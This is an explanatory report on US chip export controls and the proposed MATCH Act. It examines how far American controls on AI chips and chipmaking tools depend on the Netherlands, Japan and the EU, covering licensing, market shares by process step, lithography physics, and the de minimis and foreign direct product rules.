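# US chip export controls and their dependence on the Netherlands, Japan and the European Union

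## What are chip export controls, and what would make them alliance controls?

An export control is a rule that forbids anyone to send a listed product, program or piece of technical knowledge abroad without a government's permission. Governments have long used such rules for weapons and for "dual-use" goods, which have both civilian and military uses. In October 2022 the United States extended them to a wide range of advanced chips used for artificial intelligence (AI), and to the machines that make those chips, with China as the main target. American companies design the leading AI chips, but two of the five largest makers of the machines, ASML of the Netherlands and Tokyo Electron of Japan, answer first to their own governments.

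The MATCH Act (Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware Act), a bill before the US Congress, would give allied governments 150 days to match American controls on chipmaking tools, the machines that turn silicon wafers into chips. If they did not, the Commerce Department would apply American rules to their companies directly. The Associated Press reported on 9 December, in ABC News' *Dutch minister heads to Washington in last-ditch bid to halt ban* (2026), that the Dutch trade minister, Sjoerd Sjoerdsma, was travelling to Washington to lobby against the bill, and that Congress could vote that week.

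### Licences, and who grants them

A licence is permission to export. The exporter files an application naming the item, the buyer and the intended use, and officials grant it, refuse it or attach conditions, depending largely on the standard they apply. Under a policy of denial, they routinely refuse, so the licence requirement works as a ban. A presumption of denial is slightly softer, because officials start from refusal but the applicant can persuade them to approve. Case-by-case review has no fixed starting point.

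The present controls began with the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022), which set a presumption of denial for most applications to send the listed items to China. Applications to send tools to factories in China owned by companies headquartered in the United States or a listed partner country got case-by-case review instead.

Officials can change the standard for granting licenses without changing the list of controlled items. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) moved Nvidia's H200, a powerful AI chip, from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review. To qualify, a chip's memory must move less than 6,500 gigabytes a second, and the chip must score below 21,000 on "total processing performance", roughly the trillions of operations it can do each second multiplied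 by the number of bits in each operation. The H200 scores about 15,800, based on Nvidia's published figure of about 1,979 trillion eight-bit operations a second. The exporter must also certify, among other things, that its shipments to China and Macau will not exceed half of what it ships to American customers. Little trade had followed by July 2026, when Jeffrey Kessler, the US official in charge of export controls, told Congress of "minimal exports of any H200s to China so far", according to AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026).

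Controls also differ in whom they cover. A countrywide control restricts sales of an item to anyone in a country, while an end-user control restricts sales to named firms or factories. The best-known American end-user control is the Entity List, a public register of foreign organisations to which exporters may not supply specified items without a licence.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, enforces the American rules and usually writes them. They are set out in the Export Administration Regulations (EAR). BIS announced in *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) that the Treasury and the National Security Council had directed and written its newest chip rule. In the Netherlands, the minister for foreign trade, who sits in the foreign ministry, is responsible for export licences, and a customs office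 handles the applications. Dutch controls operate within a European Union regulation on dual-use goods. In Japan, the Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry grants licences under the Foreign Exchange and Foreign Trade Act. Each country keeps its own list of controlled goods, so a machine leaving the Netherlands can need a Dutch licence, an American one, both or neither.

Export controls restrict trade in particular items because of what those items can do, and leave other trade alone. People often loosely call them sanctions, but a sanction typically targets a particular government, company or person and cuts off most dealings with them, often by freezing assets. The Entity List has features of both, because it is an export control that applies to named parties.

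A tariff, by contrast, is a tax on imports, and the goods can still move if somebody pays it. Governments can combine tariffs with export controls. To qualify for the easier H200 review, chips must be tested in the United States and then exported from there, as Baker McKenzie explained in *BIS Revises License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities*. Washington also placed a 25% import tariff on chips of this class in January 2026, so a chip made in Taiwan for a Chinese buyer can incur the tariff when it passes through the United States.

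### How a factory makes an AI chip

Engineers at a company such as Nvidia or AMD first design the chip, using specialised software to lay out billions of transistors. They then send the layout to a contract manufacturer, usually TSMC in Taiwan. The manufacturer builds the chip one patterned layer at a time on a wafer, a thin polished disc of silicon.

Lithography prints a chip's pattern by projecting it onto a wafer coated with a light-sensitive film. Immersion DUV machines project deep ultraviolet light through a thin layer of water, which lets the lens print finer detail than it could through air. EUV machines use extreme ultraviolet light, with a wavelength about fourteen times shorter, and only ASML sells them. A factory without EUV can still print fine patterns by exposing the same layer several times on an immersion DUV machine. This costs more and spoils more chips, but it is why the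 older machines matter so much in the present dispute. ASML sold 48 EUV systems and 279 DUV systems of all kinds in 2025, according to ABC News.

The next step is etching, in which reactive gases remove the material that the printed film leaves exposed. Deposition adds thin films of metal or insulator, sometimes a single layer of atoms at a time. Inspection tools measure the result and detect defects. A modern chip takes hundreds of separate operations, and if a factory's staff cannot tell which one is going wrong, they will have to throw away much of its output. The wafer goes through these steps many times before the chip is complete, and deposition often comes before lithography.

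In packaging, the final step, workers and machines cut the wafer into individual chips, test them, and mount them on a base with electrical connections. In an AI chip, the processor usually sits beside stacks of high-bandwidth memory, which supply data fast enough to keep it working. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024) brought some of that memory under control as well.

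Five companies dominate the supply of tools for the steps between design and packaging:

| Company | Home country | Main tools |
|---|---|---|
| ASML | Netherlands | Lithography |
| Applied Materials | United States | Deposition, etching |
| Lam Research | United States | Etching, deposition |
| KLA | United States | Inspection and measurement |
| Tokyo Electron | Japan | Coating, etching, deposition |

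The official phrase "advanced-node chip" refers to this manufacturing process, not to the speed of the finished chip. For logic chips, which perform calculations, the American threshold is what the industry calls the 16/14-nanometre generation. Memory chips have separate thresholds.

### Chips, tools, and the upkeep of tools

A government that wants to limit China's computing power can withhold finished AI chips, the tools for making them, or the parts and servicing that keep installed tools running. These have different sellers, who are subject to different laws, though much public argument doesn't distinguish between them.

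The United States controls finished chips mainly through the companies that design them. Nvidia, for example, is an American company and is subject to American law wherever its chips are made. The place of manufacture still matters somewhat. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) acknowledged in 2024 that manufacturers outside the United States produce many of the controlled chips with American software, technology or tools. BIS therefore relies partly on the foreign direct product rule, under which the United States claims control over goods made abroad with such inputs.

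Chips can also be diverted after they are sold. In an indictment unsealed on 8 December 2026, the Justice Department alleged that businessmen had conspired to divert servers full of Nvidia chips to China. A Chinese company can also rent the use of chips in a third country without importing any. BIS targeted such rentals with a rule that took effect on 19 November 2026. Johnson (2026) reported in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* that the rule also requires licences for sales of advanced AI chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. The chip controls therefore need foreign help with policing, but the first seller is American, and Washington can stop a lawful sale by itself.

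The United States shares control over chipmaking tools with other governments. Washington can forbid Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA to sell, but ASML and Tokyo Electron ship from the Netherlands and Japan, which license their own exports. No American company offers a substitute for ASML's advanced lithography machines. American officials have persuaded the Dutch and Japanese governments to refuse licences, and have also claimed that American technology inside the machines gives the United States a say in their sale.

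Servicing means maintenance, spare parts, software updates and technical support for machines already delivered. It is a separate issue from sales because a sales ban does not affect the equipment China already has. According to ChinaTalk's *Will the MATCH Act Change Chip Controls?*, ASML and Tokyo Electron keep full-time staff at customers' factories to calibrate tools and swap parts, and both companies can still service equipment in Chinese plants known to make advanced-node chips. American toolmakers are not allowed to service equipment in those plants.

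A DUV machine needs its laser replaced from time to time, and the replacement may come from Cymer, which ASML owns, or from the Japanese company Gigaphoton. A rule aimed at ASML's engineers might not stop those deliveries. ChinaTalk found the MATCH Act's wording too vague to tell whether the act would stop them.

US controls also apply to people. In 2022 BIS announced that American citizens and other "US persons" need a licence to support the production of certain advanced chips in China, even where the equipment falls outside the EAR. An American engineer at a foreign toolmaker can therefore face a restriction that Dutch or Japanese colleagues do not.

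### What Washington says the controls are for

The stated purpose of the controls is to limit the computing power available to China for military and advanced AI uses. In 2022 the Bureau of Industry and Security listed these uses as nuclear weapons design, hypersonic missiles, autonomous military systems, intelligence analysis and mass surveillance. It relied heavily on China's policy of "military-civil fusion", which aims to remove barriers between civilian industry and the armed forces. If a seller cannot tell a civilian order from a military one, a ban on known military buyers will miss many military orders. That is the argument for countrywide controls, though they have the drawback of also restricting buyers with no military connection.

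If China can make its own advanced chips, it does not need to import them, so the case for controlling chips is also a case for controlling the tools used to make them. In 2024, BIS called controls on tools and their components "central" to holding back China's advanced-node production.

The reasoning behind the controls on finished chips has shifted. When BIS eased the H200 policy in January 2026, Kessler argued in a BIS statement that sales under controlled conditions would "strengthen the American technology ecosystem", an argument for selling based on commercial leadership. By November, BIS was again emphasising denial. Its *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) described the aim as preventing certain foreign actors from using computing power based on American technology to threaten the United States. The purpose of the tool controls has stayed fairly steady throughout,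 so they can be judged against it.

### Three tests for an alliance control

"Alliance control" is not a legal category, and the term is useful only for a policy that depends on allied governments. Coordination alone doesn't show dependence, because countries can coordinate their rules for convenience, and a policy might work just as well if one of them dropped out. There are three ways to check whether a policy depends on allies.

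One test is whether denial by the United States alone would stop China from getting the item. In the *Export Control Reform Act of 2018*, the statute behind the EAR, Congress declared multilateral controls "most effective" and found unilateral ones generally less effective for items widely available from foreign sources. The act also requires the President to seek other governments' cooperation. A stricter earlier law, as amended in 1988, allowed unilateral national security controls only on items with no foreign availability, according to the National Academies' *Finding Common Ground* (1991). Under some of the present chipmaking controls, an exporter can still get case-by-case review if an uncontrolled foreign product does the same job.

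The underlying concern is backfill, meaning sales by one country's firms that replace sales another country has forbidden. When this happens, the buyer still gets the machine and the American seller loses the order. The Congressional Research Service's *Export Controls—International Coordination* gives these as Congress's two reasons for wanting allies to take part. Applying the test fairly means asking what China would lack if Dutch and Japanese firms were free to sell whatever they like. The answer can be a matter of degree, because a machine that arrives late or does the job badly still slows a factory down.

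There is also a legal test, which is whether American law can bind a foreign company without help from its government. BIS can write a rule that covers a Dutch machine, but whether ASML would have to obey depends on its American parts, customers, staff and assets, and on what the United States would do if it refused. ChinaTalk lists the penalties as fines, seizure of assets and loss of access to American technology. The threat of these penalties is weaker if Washington would never impose them on a supplier its own chip industry needs.

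The last test is whether the policy would still limit China's access to computing power if the allied governments refused to cooperate. A rule could remain in force and still fail this test. A government might decline to pass matching controls but let its companies follow the American ones, or it might order them to ignore Washington. Western European governments did the latter in 1982, after the Reagan administration told American companies and their European subsidiaries to stop work on a Soviet gas pipeline to Western Europe. They ordered companies to resume work, and Washington dropped the measure a few months later. ChinaTalk doubts that the MATCH Act would go the same way, because it follows years of negotiation and threatens company sales, whereas the pipeline order affected national energy supplies. The Dutch government sees more at stake than sales. "The Netherlands will not have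 its policies dictated to it," Sjoerdsma told parliament in November 2026, as quoted in Xinhua's *Roundup* (2026), a Chinese state news agency report.

The tests can produce different results. If American denial alone would not stop the supply of a tool, but American law could force the foreign maker to comply over its government's objection, the policy would depend on a foreign company and hardly at all on an alliance. If the law worked only when that government did not interfere, the ally could veto the policy even without having signed an agreement. Results may also differ by item. The United States might be able to cut off EUV machines by itself but need Dutch and Japanese officials to stop a technician from replacing a laser in Shanghai.

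## How much of chipmaking depends on Dutch and Japanese firms?

Only Dutch and Japanese companies sell the machines that print advanced chips. For most other steps, a Chinese factory can buy from an American company, and often from a Japanese rival too. The United States therefore depends almost entirely on the Dutch and Japanese governments for some steps and only slightly for others.

TechInsights' *Top IC Manufacturing Equipment Suppliers in 2025* put the world market for chipmaking equipment at $136.2 billion. ASML sold $27.5 billion of that, about a fifth, followed by Applied Materials, Lam Research, Tokyo Electron and KLA. Together the five hold 80–85% of the market, according to *Selling the Forges of the Future*, a report by the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party on its investigation into toolmakers' sales to China. Shares by process step are a better guide to dependence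 than these totals, because a factory that lacks a lithography machine gains nothing from an extra etching machine. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) calculated the most recent such shares, by country, for 2024.

### Lithography

The Netherlands had 79% of sales across all types of lithography equipment in 2024 and Japan had 17%, by CSET's count. ASML still has no competitor in EUV lithography, according to its 2025 annual report.

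Only ASML and Nikon of Japan make immersion DUV machines for mass production, according to the Emerging Technology Observatory's *ArF immersion scanners* ("ArF" is argon fluoride, the gas in the laser that supplies the light). Lin's *Beyond TSMC and EUV*, using industry data from around 2021, put ASML's share at 91% and Nikon's at 9%. Nikon had a much larger share, 43%, of the older "dry" version of the same machine. Its position has probably weakened since then. CSET found that the Dutch share of all lithography rose by 11 percentage points between 2019 and 2024, while Japan's fell by about as much.

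If the Netherlands refused licences for immersion machines but Japan granted them, Chinese factories could still order from Nikon, which has a small share of the market. They would not get many machines soon, because by Lin's figures Nikon would have to multiply its output by about eleven to serve the whole market. Their engineers would also have to rework processes they had tuned to ASML's equipment.

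### How an old machine prints a new chip

China has never been able to buy EUV machines freely, so the governments mostly disagree about immersion DUV machines, which can substitute for EUV by using repeated exposures.

The limit on a single exposure follows from a formula called the Rayleigh criterion:

smallest feature = k₁ × λ / NA

Here λ is the wavelength of the light. NA, the numerical aperture, measures how wide a cone of light the lens can focus. The factor k₁ covers everything else engineers can improve, such as the shape of the light source. It cannot fall below 0.25 for a dense pattern of parallel lines.

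An immersion machine uses light with a wavelength of 193 nanometres. A lens in air can't have a numerical aperture above 1. The best dry machines reach about 0.93, which gives a resolution limit of 52 nanometres at this wavelength. Because water bends light more than air, immersion raises the aperture to 1.35 and lowers the limit to 36 nanometres. A standard EUV machine has an aperture of only 0.33, but its wavelength is 13.5 nanometres, so its limit is about 10 nanometres. Real machines don't quite reach these limits.

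A 36-nanometre line needs a gap of the same width beside it, so the pattern repeats every 72 nanometres. The finest wiring on a "7-nanometre" chip (the number is a trade label and doesn't match any particular dimension) repeats about every 40 nanometres, which is too fine to print with one immersion exposure.

Engineers work around the limit by splitting the pattern. They assign alternating lines to two masks, the patterned plates that the light passes through. They print and etch the first set of lines, coat the wafer again, then print the second set in the gaps. Each exposure stays within what the lens can do, and the finished lines are twice as close together. In another version, the factory prints one set of lines, deposits a thin film on their sides, and etches away the original lines, leaving two narrow lines of film for each line printed.

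Splitting a layer's pattern across more exposures adds steps, which take time and can ruin chips. The second pattern must also land within a few nanometres of its intended place. Suppose, as an invented example, that each pass leaves 99% of chips unharmed and that a chip has 20 critical layers. Then 82% of chips survive with one pass per layer, but only 55% with three. ASML therefore promotes EUV largely as a way to return to single exposures, which need fewer masks and steps and improve yield.

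A chipmaker with no alternative may still use this method despite its high cost. Lin notes that China's largest contract chipmaker, Semiconductor Manufacturing International Corporation (SMIC), reportedly used DUV machines to make the seven-nanometre chips in Huawei's phones. *The US’ Unprecedented Threat to Foreign Semiconductor Firms*, an analysis by the policy research firm Capstone, argues that SMIC can bear the higher costs and lower yields because the Chinese state backs it. A control on EUV alone therefore makes Chinese AI chips scarcer and more expensive but does not prevent their manufacture.

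Immersion machines would matter even if China had EUV. ASML says DUV machines of all types print most of the layers in microchips, and that chipmakers use both immersion and EUV on the same chip. The split-pattern method shifts work from lithography to deposition and etching, where American companies are strong, so a factory without EUV needs more of the equipment that Washington controls directly.

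### The Japanese steps around the exposure

Before each exposure, a machine called a coater/developer, or "track", spreads photoresist, a light-sensitive film, over the wafer. Afterwards it bakes the wafer and washes away the parts of the film that the pattern does not need. Tokyo Electron had 92% of world sales of these machines in 2024, and all sales of those that work with EUV, according to China Electronics News, a Chinese trade paper. Envalith, an investment research firm, puts Tokyo Electron's share at 91% for 2025. Another Japanese company, Screen, has most of the remaining sales. Applied Materials sells tools for most steps of the process, but the House Select Committee on the CCP notes that the company makes neither tracks nor lithography machines.

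A lithography machine can't work without a track. Japan therefore has leverage over advanced lithography that doesn't depend on Nikon. If Japan refused to license track exports to China, new ASML machines there would lack the tracks they need, even if the Dutch government had approved the machines.

Japanese firms also lead in wet cleaning, which removes residue with liquid chemicals. According to Lin, Screen and Tokyo Electron had 72% of the market for wet etching and cleaning tools around 2021, and Lam Research had 16%. Japan is less dominant here than in tracks because the work is simpler and more companies do it.

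In the same data, Japan supplied 53% of advanced masks, the United States 40% and Taiwan 7%. Two Japanese companies, JEOL and NuFlare, made 91% of the electron-beam machines that can draw patterns without a mask. These machines are too slow for mass-producing chips but are suited to making masks. Lasertec, also Japanese, has a near-monopoly on machines that inspect EUV masks with EUV light. This near-monopoly matters greatly to TSMC and Samsung, but it adds almost nothing to the pressure on China, which has no EUV production lines.

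Some of the most quoted figures on Japanese chemicals need the same caution. PolicyRisk's *EUV Photoresist*, a supply-chain database entry that gives little detail on its method, reports that Japan supplies 83% of the world's EUV photoresist and the United States 11%. The main makers are JSR, Shin-Etsu Chemical and Tokyo Ohka Kogyo. Chinese factories are exposed because these companies also make resist for immersion machines. A factory uses resist every day and can't store it for long, so a cut-off would begin to hurt within months, while a ban on new machines can take years to have its full effect.

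Process gases are a weaker example of dependence on Japan. Factories use dichlorosilane to deposit thin films of silicon and other materials, and Japan is the leading producer of the ultrapure grade, according to ABC News' *Japan protests as China slaps new measures against exports* (2026). But in September 2026 China obstructed this trade by requiring importers of the Japanese product to pay deposits of up to 99.2%, saying that low prices had harmed Chinese producers. The ultrapure grade may still be hard to replace, but China would hardly have made it more expensive if it feared that Japan could shut down Chinese factories by withholding it.

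### Where American companies lead

Dry etching, which uses gases, was an $18.5 billion market in 2024. American companies had 59% of it, Japanese companies 29% and Chinese companies 11%, according to CSET. Shares vary with the material being etched. In Lin's older data, Applied Materials and Lam Research had 84% of the market for tools that etch conductors, while Tokyo Electron had 60% and Lam 36% of the market for tools that etch insulators. Lam and Tokyo Electron dominate cryogenic etching, which chills the wafer to cut very deep holes, according to Tom's Hardware's *Congress moves to strip Commerce of chip export discretion*. If only the US or only Japan refused to allow exports, the other country's company would be the obvious replacement.

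American companies had 61% of the market for deposition equipment, followed by Japanese companies with 15%, Dutch companies with 11% and Chinese companies with 7%. Most of the Dutch share belongs to ASM International, a separate company from ASML that specialises in depositing films one layer of atoms at a time. Single countries dominate some types of deposition equipment. American companies had 86% of the market for physical vapour deposition, in which atoms knocked or boiled off a solid source settle on the wafer, and 78% for chemical vapour deposition, in which gases react to form a film. Japan leads in furnaces that treat many wafers at once, with Kokusai and Tokyo Electron holding 84% of that market around 2021.

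KLA is the strongest company in inspection and measurement. Castellano (2026), in *Applied Materials Lost Share Across Key Semiconductor Equipment Markets in 2025*, a market analyst's newsletter, describes it as dominant and finds that it strengthened its position further in 2025. Applied Materials, Tokyo Electron and ASML compete with it in parts of this market. These tools check the chip rather than make it, but good measurement matters more in a factory that splits its patterns across several exposures, because there are more alignment errors to find.

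American companies also lead in polishing, with 60% of sales, and in tools for advanced packaging, with 65%. A few steps don't depend on the American, Dutch or Japanese governments. Around 2021, Austria's EV Group made 83% of the machines that bond wafers together, and Germany's SUSS MicroTec made another 13%.

### Who can stop which step

The table below is a worked example showing the share of world supply that a Chinese factory could still turn to after subtracting the shares of countries that refuse to sell. It assumes that each government can stop all sales by companies headquartered in its country, but no others, and it ignores any American claim over foreign machines. A step stops if no suppliers remain, or if those that remain make only tools too crude for advanced-node chips. The percentages are arithmetic, but the verdicts on whether a step stops involve judgement. The 2024 shares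 are from CSET and the 2021 shares are from Lin.

| Step | Shares of world sales | US denial alone | Dutch and Japanese denial alone | Joint denial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EUV lithography | Netherlands 100% | Continues (100% left) | Stops (0% left) | Stops (0% left) |
| Immersion DUV lithography | Netherlands 91%, Japan 9% (about 2021) | Continues (100% left) | Stops (0% left) | Stops (0% left) |
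| Resist coating and developing | Japan 96% (about 2021) | Continues (100% left) | Stops (4% left, less advanced) | Stops (4% left, less advanced) |
| Wet cleaning | Japan 72%, US 16% (about 2021) | Continues (84% left) | Slows (28% left) | Slows badly (12% left) |
| Dry etching | US 59%, Japan 29%, China 11% (2024) | Slows (41% left) | Continues (71% left) | Slows badly (12% left) |
| Deposition | US 61%, Japan 15%, Netherlands 11%, China 7% (2024) | Slows (39% left) | Slows in some types (74% left) | Slows badly (13% left) |
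| Inspection and measurement | KLA dominant | Slows badly | Continues | Nearly stops |

If the Netherlands and Japan refused to sell their tools, three of these steps would stop, whether or not the United States joined them. A US refusal alone would not stop any step outright. In etching, deposition and cleaning, neither the United States nor the Dutch and Japanese could do much harm while the other side kept selling. If all three countries refused, the remaining suppliers would be mainly Chinese toolmakers, whose products cannot yet do the hardest jobs. Lin notes that the Chinese company AMEC has supplied etching tools for TSMC's 7- and 5-nanometre lines, though not for the finest features.

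A good objection to this reading of the table is that a factory needs every step, so one missing tool is enough to halt it, and the United States has some tools it could withhold. Around 2021, Applied Materials and Lam made all the world's electrochemical coating tools, which lay down the copper wiring. By that reasoning, the United States could stop advanced production in China by banning exports of one well-chosen tool, without help from any other country.

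The weakness of this argument is that a share of sales shows who supplies a tool today, but a ban works only if nobody else can learn to make it. In physical vapour deposition, the Chinese company NAURA went from 1% of world sales in 2019 to 10% in 2024. Over the same period China made almost no progress in lithography, with only 4% of sales even in the i-line machines that print older chips. ASML's position therefore matters more to the controls than an equally large American share of an easier step. An American ban could still cause a severe shortage until replacements arrived.

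The table also combines the Netherlands and Japan. If the Netherlands acted alone, the supply of EUV machines would stop, but Nikon could still sell some immersion machines. If Japan acted alone, ASML could still deliver lithography machines, but the factories receiving them would soon run out of tracks to pair them with.

### American and German parts in the machines

The United States has more power over lithography than it first appears. ASML relies on suppliers to make most of its parts and modules, and some of the most important come from California and Germany.

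The EUV light source is the clearest example. A generator releases about 50,000 droplets of molten tin a second into a vacuum. A laser hits each droplet twice, first to flatten it and then to turn it into a plasma so hot that it emits extreme ultraviolet light. A curved mirror gathers the light, and further mirrors direct it to the mask and then to the wafer. The system uses mirrors because glass lenses would absorb the light. ASML's San Diego subsidiary, Cymer, developed this source and makes key parts of it. The laser comes from Trumpf and the mirrors from Zeiss, both German companies.

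Americans have been involved in the technology from the beginning. In 1999 ASML joined a consortium with Intel and two other American chipmakers to use research by the US Department of Energy, and Congress had to approve the licensing, according to the encyclopedia article *ASML Holding*. ASML then acquired Silicon Valley Group, an American lithography company that also held rights to the research, and it still makes modules at that company's former plant in Connecticut. It bought Cymer in 2013. Part of its software for predicting how a pattern will print came from Brion, a Californian company it acquired in 2007.

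If the United States blocked exports of parts from San Diego, ASML could not build EUV machines. This would seriously harm the United States too, because the main buyers are TSMC, Samsung and Intel, and TSMC makes Nvidia's chips. Washington could avoid that harm only by allowing the exports and restricting where the finished machines may be sold, which relies on legal authority rather than control over supply.

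The United States has less leverage over immersion DUV, the type of machine in dispute. Cymer makes the argon fluoride lasers for these machines too, but Gigaphoton, the Japanese company that also supplies replacements, makes a competing product. An American ban on Cymer's lasers would hurt ASML until Gigaphoton increased its output, so it would work for long only if Japan joined in.

Germany has at least as much leverage over ASML as the United States does. Zeiss's chip-optics business is ASML's only supplier of lenses, mirrors and several other optical parts. The House Select Committee on the CCP quotes ASML's warning that without Zeiss it would "effectively cease to be able to conduct our business". ASML owns just under a quarter of that business, which ties the two companies together but gives the Dutch government no power over German exports. Xinhua's *European allies oppose U.S. chip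 export control bill* (2026) counts Zeiss and Trumpf among ASML's key suppliers and describes Germany as having a direct industrial stake in the dispute. China also has a little leverage, because ASML's machines contain magnets that use rare earths. In early 2024, ASML began preparing for Chinese restrictions on rare earths, and it reported no material effect on customers.

Tokyo Electron's supply chain is harder to trace because it has no single part as famous as a Zeiss mirror or a Cymer light source. Its etching and deposition tools need vacuum equipment, gas-flow controllers and radio-frequency power supplies. American companies such as MKS and Advanced Energy are large suppliers of these, but Japan has capable makers of its own, including Horiba and Daihen. Tokyo Electron also owns a cleaning-tool business in Minnesota, which it bought in 2012. The House Select Committee on the CCP claims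 more broadly that all foreign chipmaking tools contain chips produced with American technology. That may matter a great deal in law, but it is a much weaker physical constraint than Cymer's role in EUV, because an ordinary control chip is far easier to replace than a light source.

### What a market share leaves out

A factory can't quickly replace one company's etching machine with another's. Its engineers have to run test wafers, adjust temperatures, gases and timings, check that the result suits the steps before and after, and then show that yields hold up over many batches. This process, called qualification, can take a year or more for a critical step, even when the substitute is a good machine. Once a tool has passed, the factory writes it into its fixed recipe, the "process of record", and has strong reasons to keep it there. Envalith cites this kind of lock-in as a strength of Tokyo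 Electron in parts of memory production, including high-bandwidth memory.

Two suppliers with equal market shares can differ greatly in how long a customer would have to do without them. Developing a substitute from nothing can take many years. ASML began studying EUV in 1997 and introduced its main production platform in 2013. The next version, with a larger numerical aperture, should begin to support high-volume manufacturing in 2027. But in polishing, a relatively simple step, China's share rose from 1.5% to almost 11% in the year after 2022.

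Nationality is also a rough measure. The Emerging Technology Observatory, which publishes the data behind many of these figures, assigns each company to the country where its ultimate parent is headquartered, and warns that this is a poor guide to where production takes place. A light source from San Diego counts as Dutch because its maker has a Dutch parent. An American company's tool may come from a plant in Singapore or Malaysia, where another government has some authority over its export.

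CSET adds that market share is a lagging indicator and that its data omit tools a conglomerate builds for its own use. Both limitations could hide Chinese progress.

Market shares cover only a year's sales, but factories also use machines they bought years or decades earlier. About 95% of the systems ASML has sold in the last 30 years are still in use, so even under a complete ban on new machines, China could keep running its existing scanners for as long as somebody could service them.

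## How far does American law reach foreign-made tools?

The United States claims control over almost any advanced chipmaking tool bound for China that contains a chip, even if the tool has no American parts. But it does not require a licence for most of these tools when a Dutch or Japanese company ships them from its home country. The relevant licence for a typical sale by ASML or Tokyo Electron comes from the company's own government.

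Many goods are "subject to the EAR", the official phrase for American jurisdiction, but can ship without a licence. Whether a particular shipment needs one depends on the item, the destination, the buyer and the intended use. The exemption for the Netherlands and Japan applies only to the licence requirement. BIS still claims jurisdiction, and because it created the exemption by rule, it can remove it the same way, without a vote in Congress.

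### Goods of American origin

Anything made in the United States stays subject to the EAR wherever it goes. If a German factory buys an etching machine from Lam Research and later wants to sell it to a factory in Shanghai, it needs American permission to reexport the machine. The Shanghai factory would also need permission to pass the machine to another Chinese company.

Spare parts made in the United States also remain American items abroad. If ASML keeps a laser module that Cymer built in San Diego in a Dutch warehouse, it must follow American rules to send the module to China as a separate part. Once ASML builds the module into a new scanner, the scanner counts as a foreign-made item with American content, and different rules apply.

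A year after the first controls on tools, BIS's *Export Controls on Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2023) added more kinds of tool and extended the licence requirement to Macau and to "Country Group D:5", a list of countries under American arms embargoes that includes China. These rules restricted Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA directly. Their effect on a machine built in the Netherlands depended on how much of the machine was American.

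### Counting the American content

The de minimis rule sets the amount of American content that a foreign-made item can have before the United States claims jurisdiction over it:

American share = value of controlled American content / value of the finished item

Only "controlled" content counts towards the American share, meaning parts that would need an American licence if shipped separately to the same destination. An American bolt that can go to China without a licence does not count. The threshold is usually 25%, but it is 10% for a few countries under stricter embargoes, such as Iran.

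Suppose a Dutch company builds an immersion DUV machine worth €60 million, of which €6 million, or 10%, is controlled American parts. That is below the 25% threshold of €15 million, so the machine falls outside American jurisdiction under this rule.

In October 2023 BIS cut the threshold to zero for an older group of immersion DUV machines, those with an overlay error of more than 1.5 and up to 2.4 nanometres. (Overlay is how accurately a machine lines up one layer of a chip with the layer below.) With a threshold of zero, the €6 million of American parts in the example is enough to bring the machine under American law, and so is a single controlled part worth €60.

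This zero threshold applies only if the machine is going to a factory that will use it for advanced-node logic chips and the country it ships from has not put such machines on its own control list. The Bureau of Industry and Security noted that Japan had listed immersion machines in July 2023, and the Netherlands began to require licences for ASML's older models in September 2024. Allied governments could therefore control the machines themselves or have the United States do it. The MATCH Act contains a similar bargain on a larger scale.

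### Goods made with American technology

A company can get under a percentage threshold by buying parts elsewhere. The foreign direct product rule is much harder to avoid because it depends on how a product was made. The rule has existed in some form since 1959, but for decades it covered only a narrow set of goods.

In December 2024 BIS wrote a version for chipmaking tools. Covington's *US Department of Commerce Strengthens Export Controls on Advanced Computing* (2024), a law firm's summary, describes it as part of a package that extended the EAR to more items made outside the United States. A foreign-made tool on the BIS list is subject to the EAR if somebody knows, or has reason to know, that it is going to Macau or a Group D:5 country, and if any of these is true:

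- The tool is the direct product of specified American technology or software, for example because a company built it from American designs.
- The tool comes from a plant whose essential equipment is itself the direct product of specified American technology or software.
- The tool contains a part, such as a chip, that came from such a plant.

The last of these is by far the broadest. Advanced tools contain many chips, which control motors, valves and sensors, and nearly every chip factory uses equipment from Applied Materials, Lam Research or KLA. The Bureau of Industry and Security concluded from supply-chain data that any chip can be presumed to have passed through at least one qualifying American tool. It therefore told exporters to treat even a single chip in a tool as a "red flag" that they must investigate and resolve before they ship. Making a chip includes packaging and testing it,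 so a chip could qualify even if the factory that printed it had no American equipment.

The connection to America can be remote. If a factory in Taiwan uses an etching tool designed by an American company to make a €2 control chip, and a Dutch company puts that chip into the €60 million machine, the machine is subject to the EAR. Replacing all €6 million of American parts with German and Japanese ones would make no difference, because the rule has no minimum value.

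BIS also added two more zero thresholds to the de minimis rule, so that a tool containing an American-made chip would be treated the same as one containing a foreign chip made on American equipment. Otherwise a manufacturer might have been better off buying American-made chips.

The 2022 rules applied the foreign direct product rule to advanced chips and supercomputers, but not to most chipmaking tools. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security, Chinese companies of concern kept buying tools from outside the United States that depended on American technology. The bureau described the new rules, introduced two years later, as treating such tools the same as American-made ones.

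### When the buyer is on the Entity List

Putting a Chinese company on the Entity List normally restricts only items that are already subject to the EAR. The machine in the example has 10% American content, below the 25% threshold, so it could go to a listed factory without an American licence unless another rule brought it under American jurisdiction.

BIS closes this gap by attaching a numbered footnote to a company's entry on the Entity List. Footnote 1, created for Huawei in 2020, and Footnote 4, for supercomputing, each bring a set of foreign-made products under American jurisdiction when a company with that footnote is involved. Footnote 5, from December 2024, does this for chipmaking tools. Morgan Lewis' *Commerce Significantly Expands Controls on Advanced Computing and Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2024) counted 140 additions to the list that month. Nine of them, along with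 seven companies already on the list, became subject to the special restrictions on foreign-made items.

The rule for these companies covers a wider range of tools than the countrywide rule. It includes the older immersion machines, as well as etching, cleaning and inspection equipment that BIS considers useful for both advanced and ordinary chips. BIS did not think such equipment warranted a countrywide licence requirement. The restriction applies whether the marked company is the buyer, a middleman or the final user, and also if the tool will become part of equipment the company has ordered.

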